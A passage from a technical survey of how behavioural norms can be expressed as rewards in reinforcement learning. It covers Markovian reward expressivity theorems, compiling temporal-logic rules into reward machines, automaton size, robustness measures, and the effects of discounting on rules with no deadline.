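These difficulties do not arise if a norm allows only one way of acting. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markovian reward can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal, for example by rewarding each action that the policy prescribes. They consider this standard too easy to meet, so they ask when a reward can reproduce a whole ordering of policies, for three classes of task.

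In the first class, an objective ranks policies by several expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markovian reward gives the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The norm ranks policies by $1 - pk$, where $p$ and $k$ are the robot's chances of visiting the laboratory and the kitchen. No weighted sum of $p$ and $k$ gives this ranking, so no Markovian reward can express the norm, which agrees with the argument from the four paths. The theorem also rules out a Markovian reward for maximising the worst of several returns, maximising one return subject to a limit on another, or putting several returns in strict order of priority, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

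The second class covers attitudes to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The usual model applies a curved function to the total return. Skalse and Abate show that, for $\gamma \ge 0.5$, two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories in the same order only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A curved function of a return therefore cannot be the return of a Markovian reward, except in trivial cases.

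Suppose a norm has escalating sanctions, with a warning for the first offence, a fine for the second and a ban for the third, so that the total sanction grows like the square of the total violation cost. Squaring leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, but the result isn't a multiple of the total cost plus a constant, so no Markovian reward can have these sanctions as its return. However, the theorem assumes that every sequence of states and actions counts, including impossible ones. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state, a reward can reproduce any function of the total cost, because the state already reveals the past.

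Tasks in the third class, which Skalse and Abate call modal, depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. LTL has the same limitation, because a formula describes only what happens on a trajectory. A rule learner therefore has no advantage over a reward learner on such norms.

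### The axioms behind a scalar reward

According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed, all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, determine exactly what this assumes. They begin with preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and state five axioms:

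- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
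- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same transition $t$ in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1.

The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and they give each history a utility $u$. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five exactly when there is a Markovian reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$, which may vary between transitions, such that

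$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. The fifth axiom then amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Norms about the past violate this axiom. Let A be going from the hall to the kitchen and B going from the hall to the store. On their own they are equally acceptable, so the right-hand side is zero. But after a visit to the laboratory, B is better, so the left-hand side is negative. Under "exactly one", B is better after the laboratory and A is better after the corridor. Since the discount cannot be negative, no preference between A and B on their own is consistent with both. The petrol station norm reverses preferences in the same way, because the first visit fulfils it and the second breaks it.

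A Markovian reward can express the original norm if the discount is 0 for the move into the corridor and 1 everywhere else, and entering the kitchen has a reward of −1. The three permitted paths then have a return of 0 and the forbidden path has −1, as the norm requires. In effect, the discount serves as a memory. The theorem still holds, because these values make the kitchen worse than the store for a robot that starts in the hall, and no robot in this building starts there. The trick is of little practical use because it also cancels any reward for a delivery made through the corridor, and it cannot express "exactly one".

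Cost limits violate independence, as in the threshold example, and Bowling and colleagues show that they still do when there is also a task. Suppose option A earns ½ and just meets the limit, while B earns 1 and exceeds it, so A is preferable. Mixing each equally with a safe option that earns nothing brings B within the limit too. The mixture with B then earns ½ and the mixture with A only ¼, so the preference reverses. Cost limits also violate continuity. If A is exactly at the limit, mixing in any amount of an option that exceeds it makes the mixture unacceptable, so there may be no mixture of the two that is exactly as good as an option ranked between them.

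Bowling and colleagues also object that, under a cost limit, what an agent should do after a given history can depend on histories that never occurred, because a high-cost run is acceptable as long as the other possible runs would have had low costs. They consider this dependence harder to defend than rejecting independence. It seems odd for a norm of conduct, although less so for an emissions cap.

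Violating the fifth axiom, however, hardly makes a norm irrational. For example, a norm can permit drinking and driving separately but forbid driving after drinking. Bowling and colleagues suggest handling some violations of this axiom by adding information to the state.

### Enlarging the state

With only the first four axioms, a reward always exists if it may depend on the full history. The reward at each step can be the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. But computing this change can require a complete record of the past, so the usual remedy is to add a summary of the past to the state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) credits Bacchus and others with formalising problems with history-dependent rewards in 1996, and notes that many methods now build such an enlarged state. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a product MDP, in which the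 state of an automaton serves as the summary. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how much of the past the state must record in problems with a finite horizon. Two histories can share a summary if they end in the same state, every plan for the future has the same value after either one, and both conditions still hold after any common next step. Under some technical assumptions, this is the smallest summary that allows step-by-step evaluation. For the robot in the hall, it is a single bit that records whether the robot has been in the laboratory. But "never enter the same room twice" requires remembering the set of rooms visited so far, and 20 rooms have about a million such sets.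 Haskell notes that the state keeps growing with the horizon if there is no restriction on how preferences depend on the past. When the state records more, a program learning the rewards from behaviour also has fewer demonstrations for each state.

Enlarging the state also changes what is being compared, because the new reward ranks policies that have memory. Skalse and Abate exclude enlarged states by definition, since they count a reward as equivalent to an objective only if the states stay the same. Alur and colleagues allow them in their reductions. Abel and colleagues ask whether the states should change and choose to keep them fixed.

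*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward function to the syntax of a sentence, and the preferences it induces among policies to the sentence's meaning. Two rewards mean the same thing if they order the policies in the same way. Adding a memory bit lets the reward depend on more information, but it also changes the set of policies being ranked. The paper's table of goal languages lists temporal logic as more expressive than Markovian reward. This is right for reward machines, which the entry cites, but not for plain LTL, which cannot rank three guaranteed outcomes at three different levels.

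The most important question when comparing norm learners is who chooses the bit, because a bit that records whether the robot has been in the laboratory already supplies half of the norm. A reward learner given this bit only has to learn one negative reward, for moving from the hall to the kitchen when the bit is set. Without the bit, it cannot represent the norm, however much data it has. A rule learner has to discover that the laboratory matters by searching over formulas. If the reward learner scores better, that is partly because the person who designed its states included the bit.

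The agent also needs access to the bit. If only the program that computes the reward tracks it, moving to the kitchen sometimes brings a penalty of 1 and sometimes none, for no reason the agent can observe. A learner that assumes a Markovian reward will treat the difference as noise and learn an average penalty, which depends on how often the robot came through the laboratory during training.

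## How is a temporal-logic rule compiled into a reward machine?

If a norm is already a temporal-logic formula, software can work out from the formula what an agent must keep track of, so nobody has to choose the memory bit by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed translating rules from many formal languages into a common form, the reward machine. For runs that end, the translation turns the formula into a deterministic automaton, puts rewards on its transitions, and combines the result with the environment in a product MDP. An ordinary learning algorithm can then look for the best policy.

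A small change to the building gives the norm an exception. There is now a sink in the hall. Washing takes one step and leaves the robot in the hall. After visiting the laboratory, the robot must wash before it enters the kitchen. In LTLf, the norm is

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\big(\textit{laboratory} \rightarrow \psi\big), \qquad \psi = (\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{kitchen}) \vee (\neg\textit{kitchen}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{wash}).$$

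The part $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{kitchen}$ covers the case of a robot that never goes to the kitchen and so never needs to wash. The labels apply to transitions, so *laboratory* is true of the move into the laboratory and *wash* is true of the step at the sink.

### From the formula to an automaton

To find the automaton's states, we can ask after each step what the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, it must satisfy $\varphi$. After a visit to the laboratory, it must satisfy both $\varphi$ and $\psi$. Washing fulfils $\psi$ and leaves only $\varphi$. If the robot enters the kitchen while $\psi$ is still pending, nothing that happens later can make the formula true. No other situation can arise, so the automaton needs only three states, which we can name clean, contaminated and violated:

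| State | laboratory | wash | kitchen | no label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean | contaminated | clean | clean | clean |
| contaminated | contaminated | clean | violated | contaminated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in the clean state and accepts a run that ends in the clean or contaminated state. In this building, at most one label is true at a time. If several could be true at once, the table would need a column for each of the $2^3 = 8$ combinations.

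Programs usually take a longer route, which Alechina and Logan describe in *Lecture 2*. The program first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts a sequence if any series of choices leads to acceptance. It then converts this into a deterministic automaton, with a state for each set of states that the nondeterministic one could be in. Tools such as Spot and LTLf2DFA do this automatically.

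### From the automaton to a reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of labels $\mathcal{P}$ as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of states, and $u_0 \in U$ is the initial state.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ gives the next state for each state and set of true labels.
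- $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ gives the reward for the same step.

In the full definition, $\delta_r$ assigns each machine state a reward function over environment transitions, so an ordinary Markovian reward is a reward machine with one state.

For the norm, $U$ contains clean and contaminated, $F$ contains violated, and $\delta_u$ is the table above. The simplest reward is −1 for the move from contaminated to violated and 0 for every other move. Here is the machine on two runs:

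| Run | Labels | Machine states | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| laboratory, hall, kitchen | laboratory; none; kitchen | clean, contaminated, contaminated, violated | 0, 0, −1 |
| laboratory, hall, sink, kitchen | laboratory; none; wash; kitchen | clean, contaminated, contaminated, clean, clean | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Both runs end with the same move from the hall to the kitchen, but only the robot that skipped the sink gets a penalty. No Markovian reward on the rooms alone can penalize that move in one run but not in the other.

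Camacho and colleagues give a construction for several rules at once. The designer writes a list of pairs of a formula $\varphi_i$ and a reward $r_i$, and the agent should receive $r_i$ at every step at which the run so far satisfies $\varphi_i$. The construction compiles each formula into an automaton and runs all the automata side by side, so each state of the reward machine combines one state from each automaton. At each step, the machine outputs the sum of the $r_i$ whose automata are in an accepting state after that step. Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same reward as the list after every possible history. If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the machine needs at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states.

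Because the reward is given at every step where the formula holds, a robot can earn more by taking extra steps. Suppose the designer writes the pair $(1, \varphi)$ to reward obedience. A robot that goes through the laboratory and the hall to the store earns 3, because the norm holds after each of its three moves. A robot that washes ten times on the way earns 13. Camacho and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a task where an agent brings coffee to an office. They add a condition that the office visit must be the last step, so that the agent cannot collect the reward twice.

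The construction works for any language whose formulas compile into finite automata. The sets of sequences that these automata can recognise are called regular, and are the same sets that regular expressions describe. Camacho and colleagues list several suitable languages, including a version of LTL whose operators refer to the past. In that version, the norm becomes $\mathbf{G}(\textit{kitchen} \rightarrow \neg(\neg\textit{wash}\ \mathbf{S}\ \textit{laboratory}))$, where $a\,\mathbf{S}\,b$ means that $b$ was true at some point and $a$ has been true ever since. The translation doesn't always work in reverse, because LTLf cannot express every regular set. For example, no LTLf formula can check whether the robot has entered the laboratory an even number of times, although a two-state machine can. Reward machines are therefore a safer common form than formulas when some of the learners return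 automata.

### The product MDP

The agent has to see the machine's state as well as the room. The product MDP has states $\langle s,u\rangle$, where $s$ is the environment state and $u$ is the machine state, and its transition probabilities are

$$P'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

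where $L$ is the labelling function. (Once the machine is in a terminal state, it stays there and gives no more rewards.) As in the smaller product for the original norm, every policy keeps its expected return.

The building has six rooms and the machine has three states, which makes 18 room-state pairs, but only nine can occur. The entrance and the corridor occur only with clean, the laboratory only with contaminated, the hall and the store with clean or contaminated, and the kitchen with clean or violated.

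Since the product is an ordinary MDP, standard algorithms work on it. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $q(s,u,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in each pair $(s,u)$. After each step, it moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose a delivery to the kitchen gives a reward of 3, as before, the penalty for entering contaminated is 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. For a contaminated robot in the hall, going straight to the kitchen is worth $3 - 1 = 2$ and washing first is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, so the robot learns to wash first.

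Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. When a clean robot moves from the hall to the kitchen, the program can calculate which reward and machine state would have followed if the robot had been contaminated. It adds this imagined step to the training data, so each real step provides experience for every machine state. With a table of estimates, Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent tries every action infinitely often in every pair of environment state and machine state. If norms are scored by training an agent on each for a fixed time, a norm written as a visible machine may score better than the same norm written as a black-box reward, just because the agent learns faster.

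Reward shaping, which is also used to speed up learning, can make individual rewards misleading. Camacho and colleagues add a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward when the machine moves from state $u$ to state $u'$, where $\Phi$ is a number that their program calculates for each state. This leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the coffee task, the agent must not step on any decorations, yet the shaped machine gives it a reward of 0.9 for doing so at the start. The optimal policies stay the same because the discounted bonuses add up to 0.9 on every run that reaches a terminal state. But someone who inferred the norm from the signs of the rewards would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted the agent to step on decorations. In experiments, shaping sped up learning in two grid environments but not in a third with continuous movement.

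### How large the automaton can become

A short rule can require a large automaton. For example, a norm might require the robot to wash at the tenth-last step of its run. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which step that is, so it needs only 11 states. Without guessing, a deterministic automaton has to record whether the robot washed at each of the last ten steps, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states.

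The worst case is more extreme, because the nondeterministic automaton can itself be exponentially larger than the formula. A formula of length $n$ can then require a deterministic automaton with on the order of $2^{2^n}$ states. For $n = 5$, that is about 4.3 billion. Better software cannot entirely avoid this growth. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) gives formulas of length proportional to $n$ for which one type of automaton over infinite sequences needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that a similar lower bound already holds for a property that some finite part of the run always decides, so infinite sequences are not the cause.

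In practice, the automata are often smaller than the worst case. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) notes that programs can minimise automata during construction by merging states that lead to the same verdicts, which can drastically speed up later steps. Norms like the one about the kitchen also produce small automata. Having many norms at once is a more common difficulty. Ten unrelated norms with three states each can need $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ machine states, and with six rooms the product would have up to 354,294 states.

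### What the formula leaves open

Compilation preserves whether each run satisfies the formula, but a reward machine also needs numbers, which the formula does not supply. The right penalty depends on the environment and the task. In the example, the robot washes only if the penalty is above 0.3, the difference between 3 and 2.7. If washing took five steps, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.23. If the delivery were worth 30 and washing took one step, the penalty would have to exceed 3.

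Alechina and Logan avoid this by giving a reward of $-\infty$ for a violation. No other reward can compensate for breaking the rule, and they state that an optimal policy is certain to satisfy the rule if that is possible. But if the floor is slippery and every policy has some chance of breaking the rule, every policy has an expected return of $-\infty$, so the reward no longer distinguishes a one per cent risk from a certain violation.

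Sanctions may also vary by chance, as when a fine depends on the judge. An ordinary reward machine can only output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* instead gives each transition a probability distribution over rewards, and shows that two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

Another choice is whether later violations count. Suppose that the robot could leave the kitchen and carry on working. There are at least three reasonable machines:

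- The machine gives −1 on the first violation and nothing afterwards. A robot that has broken the norm once then has no further reason to obey it.
- The machine gives −1 at every step after a violation, which is what Camacho and colleagues' construction produces from the pair $(-1, \neg\varphi)$. A violation early in the run then costs more than a late one, and the robot may have a reason to end the run quickly.
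- The machine gives −1 for each unwashed visit and returns to contaminated. It counts violations and needs only two states.

Without discounting, the expected return under the first of these machines is minus the probability of a violation. It therefore ranks all policies as the LTLf formula does, including policies with a memory, and passes the strictest test of faithfulness. The machine that counts violations can rank them differently. A policy that violates the norm ten times on 5 per cent of its runs has an expected total of −0.5, and one that violates it once on 40 per cent of its runs has −0.4. This machine ranks the second policy higher, although it is eight times as likely to violate the norm at least once. Two norm learners may agree on the rule but return different machines because of a choice like this one.

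Discounting also disturbs the ranking, because it shrinks the penalty for later violations. It has the opposite effect on rewards for fulfilling a rule, where it favours haste. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, success earns a reward of 1, and a shortcut fulfils the rule on the second step with a probability of 90 per cent. The shortcut is then worth 0.81, while a safe route that always succeeds on the fifth step is worth only about 0.66. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) compile rules into machines with rewards of 1 and 0. Because of this problem, they assume that actions have deterministic outcomes, so that the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

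The reward machine depends on correct labels, and Camacho and colleagues assume that the agent can always tell which labels are true. A labelling error can have lasting effects because the machine's state depends on the labels. If a sensor misses the visit to the laboratory, the machine stays in clean, and the robot can enter the kitchen unwashed without a penalty. If the sensor reports a laboratory visit that never happened, the machine moves to contaminated and stays there until the next wash, so it penalises a permitted visit to the kitchen. A score based on the compiled machine mixes errors in the learned norm with errors in the labels, unless the evaluator uses the same correct labels for every learner.

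### Measuring how close a run came to a violation

An automaton gives the same result for a robot that stops a centimetre outside a forbidden area and one that never goes near it. Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish them by applying temporal operators to measured quantities, such as distance or speed, and giving each run a robustness value. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) defines the robustness of a condition $f(y) > b$ on a signal $y$ as $f(y) - b$. When two conditions are joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of their two values, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger. "Always" therefore takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum.

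Suppose the rule is to stay more than 2 metres from a machine. Robustness is then the robot's minimum distance from the machine, in metres, minus 2. A robot that gets no closer than 3 metres has a robustness of 1, and one that gets as close as half a metre has −1.5, whether it stays there for a second or an hour. If a rule combines distance and speed, robustness is the smaller of the two values, and which one is smaller depends on the units.

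Using robustness as the reward can also change which policy ranks higher. For example, one robot might always obey the rule with a margin of 0.1, while another has a margin of 2 on four runs out of five and −1 on the fifth. The reward would favour the second robot because its average robustness is 1.4, even though it breaks the rule on 20 per cent of its runs.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas to trigger transitions in a reward machine, partly because compiling a whole temporal rule tends to produce large automata that obscure the rule's meaning. In one experiment, agents had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, agents with the machine reached an average reward of 0.979, compared with 0.197 for agents without it. On a 7-by-7 grid, the two groups performed almost the same. The formulas in this task only check whether the agent has the key and has opened the door,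 so the result is evidence for the machine rather than for robustness values. In another experiment, a cart balancing a pole had to visit one region and then stay in another. Some training runs got stuck in the first region with a total reward of around 800. When a second machine ended any episode in which the cart stayed on the wrong side for too long, all ten training runs reached about 3,000.

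*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) instead lets each label take any value from 0 to 1. "Not" turns a value $x$ into $1-x$, and the other operators take minimums and maximums as in STL. The paper's quantitative reward monitor stores numbers, such as the lowest value so far, in registers. At every step, it gives a reward for how well the run up to then satisfies the formula. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor outputs a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, however serious the violation was.

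The experiments cover 12 environments. In each, Adalat and Belardinelli compared the quantitative monitor with an ordinary true-or-false monitor and with the environment's own hand-written reward. The score was the average degree of task completion, which the agent did not see during training. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
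| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Taxi (collecting and dropping off a passenger) | 71.19% | 46.50% | 52.76% |
| Frozen Lake (crossing ice with holes) | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Island Navigation (a safety test) | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false monitor everywhere except Frozen Lake, but the hand-written reward beat both in nine of the 12 environments. The quantitative monitor's gains were largest in tasks with continuous movement and below two percentage points in the three environments designed to test safety. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor guide in small grids because it ignores obstacles. The choice of score may also have helped the quantitative monitor. When the task is balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the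 task-completion score is the average of the same two measurements that the monitor uses for its rewards.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the size of the formula, which seems to avoid the growth described above. But this count leaves out the registers. When every label is 0 or 1, each register also holds 0 or 1, so a monitor with few states would need about $2^n$ registers to replace an automaton with $2^{2^n}$ states. The monitor's states change in the same way whatever the labels are, so a robot in the hall could tell only from the registers whether it has been in the laboratory. The paper's product MDP pairs the environment state with the monitor's state but omits the registers. Adalat and Belardinelli state that a policy on this product is sufficient, but for norms about the past, this seems to require treating the registers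 as part of the state.

### Norms that need unlimited memory

Some norms do not fit any finite machine. Suppose the robot may take any number of trays from the kitchen but must return the same number. There are $m + 1$ numbers from 0 to $m$, so a machine with $m$ states must be in the same state after two different numbers of trays. From then on it treats both cases alike, so it gives the wrong verdict in at least one. Another example is a rule that the robot must leave by exactly the route it took on the way in. Rules about runs that never end raise separate problems. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as more expressive than reward machines, because reward machines match regular expressions over finite histories.

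If runs have a maximum length, a finite machine is always possible, because there are only finitely many histories. But it may be impractically large. With four directions of movement, there are over a million possible ten-step routes.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. In the paper's main example, an agent looks for treasure in a maze and must return by the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in. On the way out, it removes the top move whenever the agent reverses it. A stack could also be used to check the rule about the trays.

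The agent's policy could depend on the entire stack, but paths of up to ten moves can produce about 1.4 million different stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top $k$ entries. With $k = 1$, there are five possibilities: the four directions and an empty stack. The top entry is enough to choose the next move home. In mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, agents that saw only the top entry learned the task every time, while agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze.

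Varricchione and colleagues also tested counting reward automata, an earlier design with counters in place of a stack. With two or more counters, these automata can represent anything a computer can calculate. They did badly in the mazes, where only one of the two versions learned even the smallest. This was partly because the counters have to encode the path as a single large number, which took so many operations that runs probably hit the experiment's time limit. In a task about matching numbers of events, the better of the two counter-based agents did about as well as the agent that saw the top of the stack.

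Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, build reward machines from a language for checking running software. Its rules can store a value and use it later, so a single rule can require an agent to observe a number $N$ and then visit a certain square $N$ times. Their agents learned this task for every $N$ from 1 to 10. Agents with counting reward automata failed above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues built those automata for values up to 3. The comparison therefore shows that the new rules are easier to write for a wide range of values. It doesn't show that agents learn better with them, and for values up to 3, one of the agents with counting reward automata learned faster.

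The language also has four verdicts instead of two: true, currently true, currently false and false. A robot that has kept the kitchen norm so far gets "currently true", since it may still break the norm. A robot that must wash at some point but has not yet done so gets "currently false", which distinguishes an unfulfilled duty from a permanent violation.

Another experiment by Donnelly and colleagues confirms that the agent needs access to the memory. With $N$ fixed at 1, agents that could see the monitor's state learned the task within 1,000 runs. An earlier system, RMLGym, used the same rule but hid the monitor's state, and its agents never learned the task reliably.

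Donnelly and colleagues note that the additional memory can give their monitors infinitely many states, in which case the usual guarantee that Q-learning converges no longer applies. It also makes norms harder to compare. An algorithm can always determine whether two finite automata accept the same sequences and, if they do not, find a sequence on which they differ. No algorithm can do this for all automata with two unrestricted counters, because such automata are as powerful as general computer programs.

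## What is lost when a rule has no deadline?

Compiling a rule into a reward machine is simplest when runs end, because a finished run shows whether the robot kept the rule. Many norms have no end point. "Never enter the kitchen unwashed" applies for as long as the robot operates, and "inspect the fire exit again and again" sets no deadline for any particular inspection. Both can be stated in LTL but are harder to express as rewards, because a sum of rewards over an infinite run usually needs discounting to stay finite.

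### How a discount factor acts as a deadline

As with the shortcut in the previous section, discounting can favour a fast but risky route. Suppose the robot must eventually reach a charging dock. A short route gets it there on the first step with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. A long route always gets it there, but only on the 20th step. Under the LTL rule $\mathbf{F}\,\textit{dock}$ the long route is better, with a probability of 1 against 0.9. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 on arrival, the routes have these values:

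| Discount factor | Short route | Long route, 20 steps | Long route, 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.377 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.819 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward favours the wrong route. Raising the factor to 0.999 corrects this when the safe route takes 20 steps, but not when it takes 200, which would need a factor above about 0.9995. Even a factor of 0.9999 fails once the safe route takes 1,055 steps. For any discount factor below 1, the reward favours the wrong route if the safe one is long enough.

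Prohibitions have the same problem in reverse. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that is certain to enter a forbidden room on its 50th step loses 0.081. A robot with a 10 per cent chance of entering on its first step, and which never enters afterwards, loses 0.1 on average. The certain violation therefore gets a higher expected reward.

### Three theorems about unlimited rules

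A designer might try to avoid this by adding rewards elsewhere or by letting them depend on the past. Alur and colleagues proved that neither helps with "eventually" if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. Their proof uses an environment that amounts to a starting room with two doors:

1. Suppose that the first door always leads to the dock, and the second leads to a waiting room that the robot never leaves. Only the first door satisfies the rule, so the reward machine must give it a higher return, by some margin $\varepsilon$.
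2. Because of discounting, there is a step $t$ after which all later rewards together add at most half of $\varepsilon$.
3. Now let the waiting room open onto the dock with a tiny probability at each step, so that the robot is very probably still waiting at step $t$. The second door's return hardly changes, although it now leads to the dock with certainty in the end.
4. Let the first door fail with a tiny probability. Its return is still the higher one, but it now reaches the dock with a probability below 1.

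The machine therefore makes the wrong door optimal. For example, if the reward is 1 on arrival, the discount factor is 0.999 and the waiting room opens once in 10,000 steps on average, waiting is worth only about 0.09. The proof does not depend on the number of machine states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. A small change adapts it to "always". The earlier one-way door example showed that discounting cannot preserve the whole ranking of policies, and here it does not preserve even the best policy.

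Limit averages do better. For "eventually", Alur and colleagues use a machine with two states that gives 0 at each step before the robot reaches the dock and 1 afterwards. A finite wait doesn't affect the long-run average, so the average is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it never does. The expected average equals the probability of arriving, whatever the policy and the transition probabilities. Arriving after a million steps counts as much as arriving at once, which matches the meaning of "eventually". For "always", the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on.

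The third theorem concerns rules such as "inspect the fire exit again and again", or $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,b$, where $b$ is true whenever the robot inspects. The obvious machine gives a reward of 1 for each inspection. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes two policies that show how this kind of reward can favor the wrong one. The first is certain to do what the rule requires once every ten steps. The second has a one-half chance of doing it at every step and a one-half chance of never doing it. Only the first policy is certain to satisfy the rule, but its average reward is 0.1, while the second's is 0.5.

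Alur and colleagues proved that every limit-average machine that reads only labels has this weakness. To match the rule, the machine must give a higher average reward to inspecting at every step than to never inspecting. Because it has finitely many loops of states, there is a smallest margin between the averages of loops with constant inspections and those with none. Suppose a robot goes around an inspection-free loop a great many times, inspects once, and repeats this forever. Its average is almost the same as if it never inspected. An alternative that inspects at every step, but has a slight chance of never inspecting at all, gets more reward even though it is worse under the rule.

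### A machine that depends on the environment

Alur and colleagues left open whether a designer could succeed by building a different machine for each set of states and actions. Le and colleagues answered yes in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. Their theorem covers all ω-regular rules, meaning those over infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check. These include every LTL formula.

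Their construction starts from the product of the environment and the rule's automaton. In a finite product, a robot almost surely settles eventually into an end component, a group of states and actions in which it can stay forever and get from any state to any other. Some end components allow the robot to obey the rule forever. Rewarding it just for being in one of these is not enough, because it could sit in the hall and never go to the fire exit. Le and colleagues therefore fix one action for each state, chosen so that the robot obeys the rule if it keeps to these actions. The machine gives 1 per step while the robot keeps to them, and 0 forever once it departs from them. This machine needs only one more state than the automaton, but to build it the designer must know which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities.

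Without that knowledge, the machine has to record every transition of the product that the robot has made so far. It uses this record to identify which patterns of action seem to obey the rule. If the robot departs from the chosen pattern, it receives no more rewards until it discovers a new transition.

The memory makes the machine's size exponential in the number of conceivable transitions. Even the petrol-station example, with two states, two actions and three automaton states, has 24 conceivable transitions and so up to $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) possible records. A single run passes through at most 25 of them, because the record can only grow.

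This theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because the machines have different information. A machine that reads only labels must work in every building, and there is always one where the gap between inspections is too long for it. Le and colleagues build their machine after the states and actions are known, and the machine can read both. It can therefore detect that the robot's pattern of action leads back to the fire exit and give the full reward during a long gap.

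Le and colleagues also prove that near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the rule. Alur and colleagues prove in another theorem that discounted rewards cannot provide this guarantee, even if the translation may enlarge the environment one step at a time. But Le and colleagues' translation does not preserve the ordering of policies. Suppose the chosen pattern alternates between the hall and the fire exit, and a robot pauses for one step in the hall between inspections. The robot obeys the rule with certainty, but its average reward is 0. The machine is therefore suitable for training an agent but poorly suited to judging whether observed behaviour complies with a norm.

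### Earlier schemes and their unknown thresholds

Researchers had been turning such rules into rewards for years before these theorems. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used Rabin automata. These have pairs of state sets $(G_i, B_i)$ and accept an infinite sequence if, for at least one pair, it visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. The method rewarded the agent in $G_i$ and penalized it in $B_i$. Each pair had its own reward function, so the agent trained once for each pair, and a graph algorithm then checked which of the learned policies obeyed the rule. According to the paper's theorem, if some policy obeys the rule with certainty, the method finds one for at least one pair once the discount factor and the penalty are large enough.

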